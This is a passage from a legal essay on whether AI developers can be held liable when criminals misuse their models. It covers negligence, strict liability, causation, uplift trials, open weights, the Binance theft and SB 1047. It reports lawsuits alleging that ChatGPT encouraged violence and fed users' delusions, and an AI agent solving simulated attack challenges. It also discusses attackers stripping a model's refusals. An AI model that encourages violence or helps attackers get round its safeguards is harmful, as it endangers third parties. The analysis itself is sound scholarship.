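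Courts could extend product liability to free releases, but it reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a small app could be liable for its defects. Negligence avoids that problem because a court can ask what care each person should have taken.

### Books that helped people do harm

Developers can also argue that a model's output is information, and that courts seldom hold publishers liable for what readers do with information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

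The same court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A model that writes an attack program, runs it and corrects the errors is much more like a tool than an encyclopedia is. A developer also trains the system that produces the answers, whereas Putnam didn't write the mushroom book.

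In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), families sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, after a man used it to murder a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. An appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not bar the suit. Paladin had conceded, for the purpose of arguing its First Amendment defence, that it intended to help criminals. It later settled.

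Few developers would make that concession, and a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. Someone who advertised an "uncensored" model to hackers would be at greater risk under *Rice*, because a jury could infer from the advertising that the seller wanted to help them.

### Knowing that some users are criminals

The plaintiffs who sued Paladin relied on aiding and abetting, a claim that the defendant knowingly helped someone else commit a wrong. The US Supreme Court has since limited such claims in two unanimous decisions.

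In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism statute. The companies knew the group used their platforms, and the family said they had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court held that the companies were not liable, because they had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The Court left room for claims against businesses that supply terrorists with unusually dangerous goods.

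In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers, saying they knew that some dealers were supplying drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, but not if they knowingly break certain laws. Mexico tried to use that exception by alleging that the gun makers had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes. The Supreme Court ruled that knowing in general that some dealers were breaking the law, and failing to impose stricter controls on them, was not enough.

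These decisions make an aiding claim very difficult against a developer who knows only that some users will be criminals. The claim would be stronger if the developer learned that a particular customer was attacking a power company and kept serving that customer. The decisions don't rule out a negligence claim, which doesn't require knowing participation in the crime. The gun makers' main protection was the statute, and AI developers have no equivalent.

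### Liability without carelessness

Weil proposes classing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for some misuse. If Meta published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, he thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if the release merely helped Chinese companies catch up, and the added pressure led OpenAI to release something dangerous, he considers Meta too remote from the harm to be liable.

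Existing cases give little support for this. Courts generally apply the rule to people who use a dangerous thing and refuse to apply it to people who sell one. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 case about a revolver, the Oregon Supreme Court said that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in improper use. On that reasoning, the attackers in the blackout carried on the dangerous activity, while the developer supplied the means.

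The most recent Restatement also excludes activities in common use from strict liability. Ramakrishnan expects many developers to have models with dangerous abilities, which would make it harder to call releasing such models uncommon. The legal argument for strict liability would therefore weaken as more criminals gained access to them. A legislature could remove these obstacles, and Weil would prefer that to waiting for judges to do it.

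Ramakrishnan also objects to the scope of strict liability for misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, even though teaching programming is useful and the developer was not careless. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, but courts would then have to decide which abilities qualify. Running a long cyberattack without human help surely would. Finding flaws in complicated software might not, because defenders need that ability too. Ramakrishnan argues that drawing any sensible line would require the same comparison of risks and benefits that negligence already requires.

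### Judging the release itself

Weil expects negligence cases to depend on a developer's tests rather than its decision to release. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he says that negligence doesn't cover harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Strict liability can cover such harm.

The difference matters for a careful release of the model from the earlier calculations. The safeguards cost $30 million a year and leave $20 million of expected harm, while release earns the developer an extra $40 million. Suppose that release may also benefit other people, for example by helping independent researchers find and repair software flaws, and that the developer can pay in full and is sure to face any judgment it deserves.

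| Legal rule | Benefits to others: none | Benefits to others: $60 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for society | Withhold | Release with safeguards |
| Strict liability | Withhold | Withhold |
| Negligence, examining only safeguards | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards |
| Negligence, examining the release too | Withhold | Release with safeguards |

Strict liability stops the useful release because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only some of the benefit. Narrow negligence permits the harmful release because the developer never pays for the remaining $20 million in harm. A court that also judges the decision to release would permit the useful release and stop the harmful one, if it can estimate the benefits and the danger.

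Ramakrishnan argues that courts already have this power. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a passer-by injured by a cricket ball, a judge said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, with no exception for the decision to go ahead.

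These examples don't fully support Ramakrishnan's argument. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easy case, but a powerful model may help millions of people and also be useful to a few murderers. The cricket club won its case because the risk was small. A jury weighing a model's worldwide benefits against the danger of a catastrophe would have a much harder job than either court had. Judges can also avoid the comparison by ruling that the developer owed no duty.

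Negligence law may still work well for judging a developer's choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A victim need only argue that the developer should have kept control of the model, not that it should never have released it. Hosting is a specific precaution with a known alternative, so a court may find it easier to judge than the value of the whole technology.

Under strict liability, a subsidy of the kind Weil proposes, $60 million a year in this example, could make the useful release worthwhile. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could design subsidies precisely enough. Suppose a user requests code that is probably for defending a network but could help an attacker. Even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by making its model refuse, unless the subsidy depended on answering such requests. Governments would also have to estimate the benefits before a disaster,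 whereas courts would estimate them afterwards. Ramakrishnan's objection is more convincing for everyday answers like this one than for occasional decisions to publish weights, which officials could consider one at a time.

Under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell executives that better testing may save the firm from a ruinous judgment. Strict liability would weaken that argument. Negligence also gives plaintiffs more reason to investigate how the company made its decisions, and what they find can damage its reputation or prompt regulators to act.

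### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a crime, that is normally the criminal, who only has to decide not to commit it. But damages are a weak deterrent to a criminal with little money.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that makers should pay when someone misuses their product and does more harm than the misuser could pay for. A group with $1 million that causes a $1 billion blackout could pay for only 0.1 per cent of the damage. If the maker were not liable, nobody able to pay for the rest would have a financial reason to prevent the blackout.

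Wentworth's rule would cover almost every catastrophe, but also many ordinary crimes, since few murderers could pay the full value of a life. Kitchen knife makers would have to pay for stabbings, although they can do almost nothing to prevent them. A company that can pay for a crime can't necessarily prevent it, and a developer that publishes weights can do little to prevent misuse afterward.

Dean Ball favours a larger role for contract and narrower duties in tort. A developer and a hospital that builds on its model can agree on who will monitor users, who will pay for different failures, and a price that reflects the risk. They know their own business better than a jury does. But the residents of the blacked-out city signed no contract with anyone involved. If the developer also owes them no duty in tort, it can settle its risks with its customers while leaving people outside those contracts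 unprotected.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether safety efforts should focus on the developer. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email to employees, the request may not show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud. The danger is often in a link that the criminal adds later. Email providers and web browsers can check that link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

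This suggests that more of the legal duty should fall on deployers and on the organisations that criminals attack. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng similarly argues that liability should attach to specific applications and never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to exempt developers from all liability for misuse, though he agrees that in some cases liability should fall on those downstream of the developer. If a university negligently retrains a sound model and the retrained model misdiagnoses a patient, he would hold the university responsible unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

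The blackout shows how hard it can be to identify who could prevent the harm most cheaply. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities. If the developer's safeguards cost $30 million a year, the same money would give each utility $10,000 a year. That would buy little security, but it would also help against attackers who used another model or none. The developer's safeguards might protect hospitals and water companies as well as the grid, as long as users could not remove them.

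Context matters less for some requests. A detailed procedure for making a virus more contagious is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and most people have no legitimate need for it. The developer of a hosted model can also see much more when the model works for hours as an agent than when it writes one email, because the conversation may reveal the target and the plan. If a developer and a utility were both careless, courts can hold both responsible for the same harm and, in many states, divide the damages between them.

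### Victims of chatbot users begin to sue

The first suits over violence by chatbot users will test some of these arguments. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in December 2025, concerns a man who killed his mother. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him, and that OpenAI had cut its planned safety testing from months to a week. According to Ramakrishnan, it also alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that the testing had been shortened.

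Victims of an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor brought a federal case against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. In another filing in Florida, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman, saying it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

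The number of cases rose sharply after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI could have prevented the attack (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). Dupré counted 30 new Tumbler Ridge suits in early September, among a total of more than 50 suits against OpenAI that also covers other kinds of harm (*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a personalised plan to murder him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

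The duty to warn has a well-known precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that a company has a comparable responsibility for a chatbot's users, even if no employee read the conversation. The Florida plaintiffs might do better with *Stevens*, the anthrax case, because Florida's Supreme Court decided it and federal courts follow a state's highest court on that state's law. They would then have to show that OpenAI helped create the danger.

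A widow whose husband died in the Florida shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. A ruling for her would help victims of deliberate misuse, who would face the same free-speech defence.

Other rulings may apply less easily to the blackout attack. Several of these suits allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence or reinforced a delusion, which a jury can readily see as a fault in the model. Ramakrishnan thinks such behaviour should by itself be enough evidence of carelessness to let a jury decide the case. The blackout attackers needed no encouragement, and their model competently did what they asked.

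The suits also concern a hosted service. If courts create a duty to watch for violent users, a developer that has published its model's weights cannot carry it out. Some developers might then publish weights partly to avoid the duty. Negligence law can discourage this only if courts are willing to treat giving up control of a model as a possible failure of care.

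## Proving that the model caused the harm

A blackout victim who convinces a court that the developer was careless must still prove that the carelessness caused the injury. The victim must show that the attackers used this developer's model, that they would have failed without it, and that the release was not too remote from the injury. Investigators of a cyberattack may not know whether the attackers used AI at all, whereas people rarely doubt which car hit a pedestrian in a road accident.

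### Finding out which model the attackers used

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can log which account sent it, when, and what the model answered. Investigators who found the attack program on the electricity company's machines could ask developers to search their logs for the same code. A match would identify the model and show how much it had contributed. Logs have gaps, though, because criminals open accounts under false names and developers delete old conversations to protect customers' privacy.

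When attackers run open weights on their own machines, the developer receives no data about what they did. If the attackers live within reach of the police and haven't wiped their disks, police who seize the machines might find the weights and some saved conversations. Investigators may be unable to tell from the program left on the victim's systems which model wrote it.

AI agents can make harm even harder to trace. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that saved time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had begun. After a real attack of that kind, investigators would have to work out what each model had done.

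Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation gives developers a reason to publish a model's weights, the riskier form of release. The developer with $60 billion and an even chance of a judgment had an exposure of $30 billion. If publishing the weights cut that chance to one in twenty, its exposure would fall to $3 billion, and even the $5 million filter would no longer be worth buying. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can treat the publication itself as careless. But this helps only if victims can identify the model.

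### Would the attackers have succeeded anyway?

Even if the police find the model on the attackers' computers, the victim must prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the model. The attackers might otherwise have used a search engine, hired an expert or switched to another company's model.

Imagine that 1,000 groups attack companies in a year. Using only search engines and other ordinary means, 10 per cent would succeed. With the model, 15 per cent do. The model has therefore raised the number of successful attacks from 100 to 150, and it accounts for 50 of the 150, or one third. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, the share of successes that the model accounts for is

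(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Civil plaintiffs must ordinarily show that their account is more likely than not, which means a probability above one half. If the model raised the risk by half and the 150 victims have no evidence beyond these rates, the probability that the model made the difference for any one of them is only one third, so none of them recovers anything. That probability exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the risk (p₁ > 2p₀).

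Under a proportional rule, the developer would instead pay each victim one third of the loss. The table compares the two rules, assuming that each successful attack costs $10 million.

| Success rate with the model (10% without it) | Share due to the model | Harm the model adds | Damages under "more likely than not" | Damages under a proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | One third | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
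| 20% | One half | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| 25% | Three fifths | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under the usual standard, a developer pays too little if its model less than doubles the risk of harm, and too much if it more than doubles the risk. A developer whose model is near that doubling point has a strong reason to keep it just below, but little reason to reduce the risk further.

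American courts have used the doubling test in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, and a federal appeals court required statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The court added that evidence of a smaller increase might be enough when combined with other evidence about the particular plaintiff.

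Such evidence could matter a great deal for AI, because the average hides large differences among attackers. If lone novices succeed 1 per cent of the time without a model and 5 per cent with it, the model accounts for four fifths of their successes. If a government's hackers succeed 60 per cent of the time without it and 66 per cent with it, the model accounts for only one eleventh of theirs. Victims would therefore find causation hardest to prove in attacks by the most capable attackers, who may also do the most damage. Causation would also be hard to prove if the attackers could afford to hire an expert, even if they know nothing about hacking themselves.

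A log of an attacker's conversations with the model can be better evidence of whether the model caused the harm than any average of its effect across users. The log might show that a group failed for six months, pasted its error messages into the model and broke in the next day, or that an expert used the model only to translate an email.

The simple calculation also assumes that the model never causes an attack to fail. Suppose it causes 30 attacks to fail that would have succeeded, and 80 to succeed that would have failed. The total is still 150, but the model now accounts for 80 of them, or 53 per cent. A model can also lead more people to attempt attacks. If it increases the number of groups from 1,000 to 1,600, and 15 per cent of them succeed, there are 240 successful attacks instead of 100. The model accounts for 58 per cent of those, although it raised the success rate only from 10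 to 15 per cent.

### What uplift trials can prove

Researchers estimate p₀ and p₁ by giving a model to some people and only ordinary internet access to others. The results vary widely with the task.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. If each correct answer were a successful attack, the model would account for 76 per cent of the attacks by people who used it, and a court could easily find causation.

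Practical work gave a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to an AI group or an internet group and had them work alone in a laboratory for eight weeks. The main test was whether they completed a sequence of tasks relevant to making viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

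So few people finished that this comparison could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers therefore pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.42, AI accounts for 30 per cent of successes. At the bottom of the range it makes success less likely, and at the top it accounts for 62 per cent of successes. A plaintiff relying on this trial alone would lose, but the trial does not rule out that AI doubles the chance of success.

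A study can also find a real danger that falls short of the legal standard. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Nobody carried out any of the plans. Experts graded them without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, and only the radiological plans met that threshold. Meeting it is a sensible warning sign for a developer, but it doesn't establish for a court whether the model would double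 an attacker's chance of success.

In cybersecurity, the evidence changed within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND, a research institute, ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Most of AI's estimated effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

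An 18-point gain could fall above or below the legal threshold, depending on the starting rate. If the success rate rose from 10 to 28 per cent, the model would account for 64 per cent of successes, compared with 31 per cent if the rate rose from 40 to 58 per cent. A court therefore needs both rates, not just the difference. Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most at the beginning, perhaps partly by motivating them to continue. This supports the concern that models create new attackers. A trial cannot measure that effect directly because its organisers recruit all the participants.

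By April 2026, an AI agent could do the work itself. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same challenges with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. People had almost never completed the harder challenges, so if a novice used such an agent in a comparable real attack, a court could readily find that the novice would have failed without it. But nobody was defending the simulated systems, and a real electricity company might have detected the agent and stopped it.

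These results also show how quickly a trial can go out of date. An expert witness who relied on the 2025 trial in a lawsuit over a 2026 attack would badly understate what the attackers could do. Researchers also don't know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect on biology, according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*. Volunteers may give up sooner than terrorists would, but they also work in an equipped laboratory and don't have to hide from the police.

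### When another model would have done as well

These trials compare AI with no AI, but a developer facing a lawsuit will argue that its model should be compared with a rival's. Suppose attackers succeed 2 per cent of the time with a search engine, 14 per cent with a rival's model and 15 per cent with the defendant's. The defendant's model then accounts for 87 per cent of its users' successes if the alternative is the search engine, but 7 per cent if the alternative is the rival's model.

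The biology trials by Zhang et al. and Hong et al. can't settle this dispute, because participants could use models from several companies. The results show the effect of having a choice of models, but not how much difference withdrawing one would have made.

The first developer to release a dangerous ability is therefore the easiest to sue. Once others have released equally capable models, each developer can argue that its own made no difference, even though attackers would be much less dangerous without any of them. Courts already make an exception for some harms with more than one sufficient cause. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. That exception may not apply when the attackers used only one model, because both fires burned the house, while the unused models played no part in the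 attack.

A victim could reply that a developer should not escape liability just because its competitors would have been equally careless. That reply is stronger against a company that released a model early and prompted others to follow than against one that published the tenth model of its kind. SB 1047 addressed a related problem by excluding harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

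### Connecting the harm to the careless act

Under negligence, a claimant must prove that the attack would have failed without the developer's carelessness, not just that it would have failed without the model. Suppose the developer should have added a safeguard that would have cut the attackers' success rate from 15 to 12 per cent. The model accounts for 5 of every 15 successes, but the missing safeguard for only 3.

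Weil considers this a strong reason to prefer strict liability, under which the victim only has to trace the harm to the model. In a negligence case where the developer skipped a test, for example, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have changed or withheld the model. Amazon's trial comes closer than the others to providing such evidence. Amazon then added safeguards against the radiological danger and repeated the test, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. A company that released the earlier version after such a comparison would have trouble denying that the safeguards mattered.

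Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules when requiring strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her lawyers could not directly prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had killed her. Calabresi, by then a federal judge, reasoned that when an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

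On that reasoning, a developer that carelessly skipped tests for hacking ability might be liable for a blackout. But the blackout has more possible explanations than the disease did, because skilled hackers could have caused it without any model. *Zuchowicz* is more useful to a victim who has already shown that the model played a part than to one who still has to prove it.

Ramakrishnan adds that judges are more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If so, precautions make a court less likely to find a developer careless and less likely to ease the victim's burden of proving causation.

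### Everyone who acted after the release

Many people may act between a model's release and a death in hospital. In the blackout case, someone may have written the software that removed the model's refusals, and the attackers chose the target. The electricity company may have neglected a known flaw, and the hospital stored too little fuel.

Even if a judge accepts that the developer had a duty to guard against the attackers' crime, proximate cause limits which of the resulting harms the developer is liable for. Courts commonly ask whether the harm was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If releasing the model was careless because criminals might use it to shut down a power grid, the death of a patient who depended on electricity falls easily within that risk. It is much more doubtful that the risk includes a crash a week later involving a lorry delivering spare generators.

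The developer may still be liable even if the hospital and the electricity company made mistakes, because a reasonable developer would expect some hospitals to be careless and some software to be left unpatched.

Causation is harder to prove when someone else has changed the model. Removing refusals exposes an ability the developer built. But if the original model raises attackers' success rate only from 10 to 11 per cent, and a stranger then raises it to 15 by training the model on attack programs, most of the added danger comes from the stranger's work. Tests of the original model would understate that danger unless the developer also tried retraining it.

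*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers with operators of nuclear plants, who remain liable for harm that others cause if the plant's security was inadequate. It concludes that AI companies should also remain responsible when others misuse their systems. The comparison fits a company that hosts its model better than one that publishes the weights, because a company can't secure weights it has already published.

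### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. AI was involved in one known step of the theft.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the findings of the company's own investigation. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the exchange's wallets.

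Ori Segal, who runs a security company, described the other steps as traditional hacking in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attackers did.

Suppose Binance sued the developer of the model behind its internal tool. Binance should be able to identify that model easily because it operated the tool, but its records may not cover every model the hackers used. If the hackers also used an open-weight model to write the fake recruiter's messages, Binance would have no log of it. Segal judged that those steps did not require a model, but the hackers may still have used one.

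The main dispute would be but-for causation, meaning whether the hackers could have reached the two developers' systems without the tool. The tool could be a but-for cause even though the other steps needed no AI, because a theft can fail if a single necessary step fails. But the hackers had already broken into two engineers' computers and spent months on the operation. If they had a 90 per cent chance of finding another way in, the tool accounts for only a tenth of the probability of the theft. Binance would then get nothing under the usual standard, but could claim a tenth of its loss under a proportional rule.

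Binance would also have to explain its own part in the theft. It decided what its AI tool could access, and Segal listed an overly broad software permission among the hackers' methods. A court might well place most of the responsibility on Binance as the deployer, or hold that its contract with the developer settled who was responsible. The loss has also changed, since about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance has replaced everything its customers lost.

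A lawsuit over the theft would therefore be weak even though the AI tool's role is known. Investigators can rarely expect such a detailed account when the attackers supply their own model.

### Making the developer disprove causation

A court can shift the burden of proof, so that the developer loses unless it shows that the harm would have happened without its model. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The law required a lifeguard or, in place of one, a warning sign, and the hotel had provided neither. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

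A hosted model's logs help the developer stop an attack and provide evidence if the attack succeeds, much as a lifeguard can prevent a drowning or witness one. If a developer carelessly publishes weights and so can't keep logs, a court could use *Haft* to make it bear the resulting uncertainty about causation. That would give developers less reason to publish weights to avoid detection.

But everyone in *Haft* knew whose pool it was, whereas victims of an attack involving open weights may not know whose model the attackers used, or whether they used one. Making a developer disprove involvement would expose it to claims over almost every cyberattack, and it would have no records to defend itself with. Shifting the burden of proof is fairer if victims must first identify the model, but for open weights that limits it to cases where police seize a computer or an attacker confesses.

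Shifting the burden also changes the result mainly when nobody has measured the model's effect. In the original example, the developer could win by showing that two thirds of the successful attacks would have happened anyway. The shift could be useful because a developer that might have to disprove causation has a reason to run an uplift trial before release, while ordinary liability often gives it a reason not to.

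### Paying in proportion to the risk

A proportional rule would remove the sudden jump in liability when risk doubles. Courts already do something similar in medicine. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when he had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5 per cent of the damages for his death, though it limited its ruling to medical malpractice.

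Applied to AI, the rule would make a developer's expected payments match the harm its model adds, if the court estimates the share correctly and the developer can pay. It could also ease the judgment-proof problem, because the developer with $20 billion would have just enough to pay one third of a $60 billion loss.

The drawback for victims is that even those the model did injure would receive only a third of their losses. Courts would also hear more lawsuits, since a developer whose model raised a risk by only 5 per cent would still owe something. And the parties would fight over what to compare the model with. The developer in the earlier example owes 87 per cent of the loss if its model is compared with a search engine, but 7 per cent if it is compared with a rival's model. If courts always chose the rival's model, a group of equally dangerous models could cause great harm while each developer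 paid almost nothing.

Proportional liability works for open weights once someone has identified the model. Trials of the model can provide rough probabilities, so a court doesn't need the attackers' conversations. A court could also reduce the developer's share if it was unsure which model the attackers used. If there were a 60 per cent chance that they used the developer's model, and its use would account for a third of their success, the developer would owe 20 per cent of the damages. But a court would need some evidence for the 60 per cent, or victims could collect damages from whichever developer they chose to sue.

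### Dividing the bill by market share

Sometimes a victim knows what kind of product caused the injury but not who made it. The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

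The approach seems suited to open weights because it doesn't require victims to identify the model. But DES came from a common formula, so a company's sales were a reasonable measure of the danger it had created. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and people can copy open weights without any sale or record.

Suppose one developer's model accounts for 90 per cent of downloads but only a fifth of AI-assisted attacks, and a smaller developer's model accounts for the rest of both. If liability for a $1 billion loss were divided by downloads, the first developer would pay $900 million and the second $100 million. If it were divided by misuse, the first would pay $200 million and the second $800 million. Dividing by downloads would punish the safer developer for being popular, but dividing by misuse requires evidence that victims lack.

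*Sindell* also addressed only who made the drug, but a blackout victim might not know whether AI made any difference. If AI accounts for a third of the risk, the developers should divide only a third of the loss among themselves. Some developers may also be bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. A court might use market shares for a group of very similar open models, but for models in general, market share would be a poor guide to who created the danger.

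### Finding and keeping the evidence

American plaintiffs can already demand relevant documents once a lawsuit is under way. For a hosted model, these could include the attackers' conversations with it, the developer's safety tests and messages about ignored warnings. Reaching that stage is often difficult, because a victim who can't identify which model the attackers used may have no one to sue.

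The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The presumption would not have helped a victim identify which system the attackers used. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, but its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and contains rules on disclosure and presumed causation. That directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will not apply to every developer that publishes weights.

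Disclosure is useful only if records exist. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation can reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. Ramakrishnan warns that records also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew about the risk. Both can be right about different companies. Those with the most to hide have the least reason to keep records voluntarily, but a legal duty would require them to do so.

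For hosted models, such a duty could cover customers' identities, requests and answers, with strict limits on who may see them. The retention period matters because the Binance hackers worked for nearly five months, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost most of the record of what they did. But long retention also puts millions of innocent people's conversations at risk of being stolen by hackers.

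Open-weight developers cannot record what happens on other people's computers, even if the law requires logging. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make harm traceable to their models, as far as reasonably possible. A website could record who downloads the weights, but people can then pass copies on many times. A developer could hide an identifying mark in the model, though investigators would usually need the attackers' copy to check for it, and retraining might erase it.

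Developers of open weights can still record what their models could do at release. A useful test would compare how often attackers succeed using a search engine, the best model already available for download, and the new model with its refusals removed. A court could use these rates to set a proportional award if the police later identify the model. The rates would also show whether publication added much to the danger from what was already available. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and GovAI warns that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules. Developers are therefore unlikely to run many of them unless a law makes them wait.

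## SB 1047 and the developers who publish model weights

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to assess their largest models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them, and it would have let the state sue for damages if a developer's carelessness led to harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Many opponents thought the bill would stop developers from publishing model weights, and their objection applies to almost any law that makes developers pay for misuse.

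### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Meta had not published the weights of any model that large. The largest it had published, Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. A state agency could have changed the number of calculations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. Lee pointed out that as computing became cheaper, companies could train increasingly powerful models without spending that much.

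The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that committed serious crimes with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable severity. The five-day blackout would have qualified if the attackers' model had done the hacking or explained exactly how to do it.

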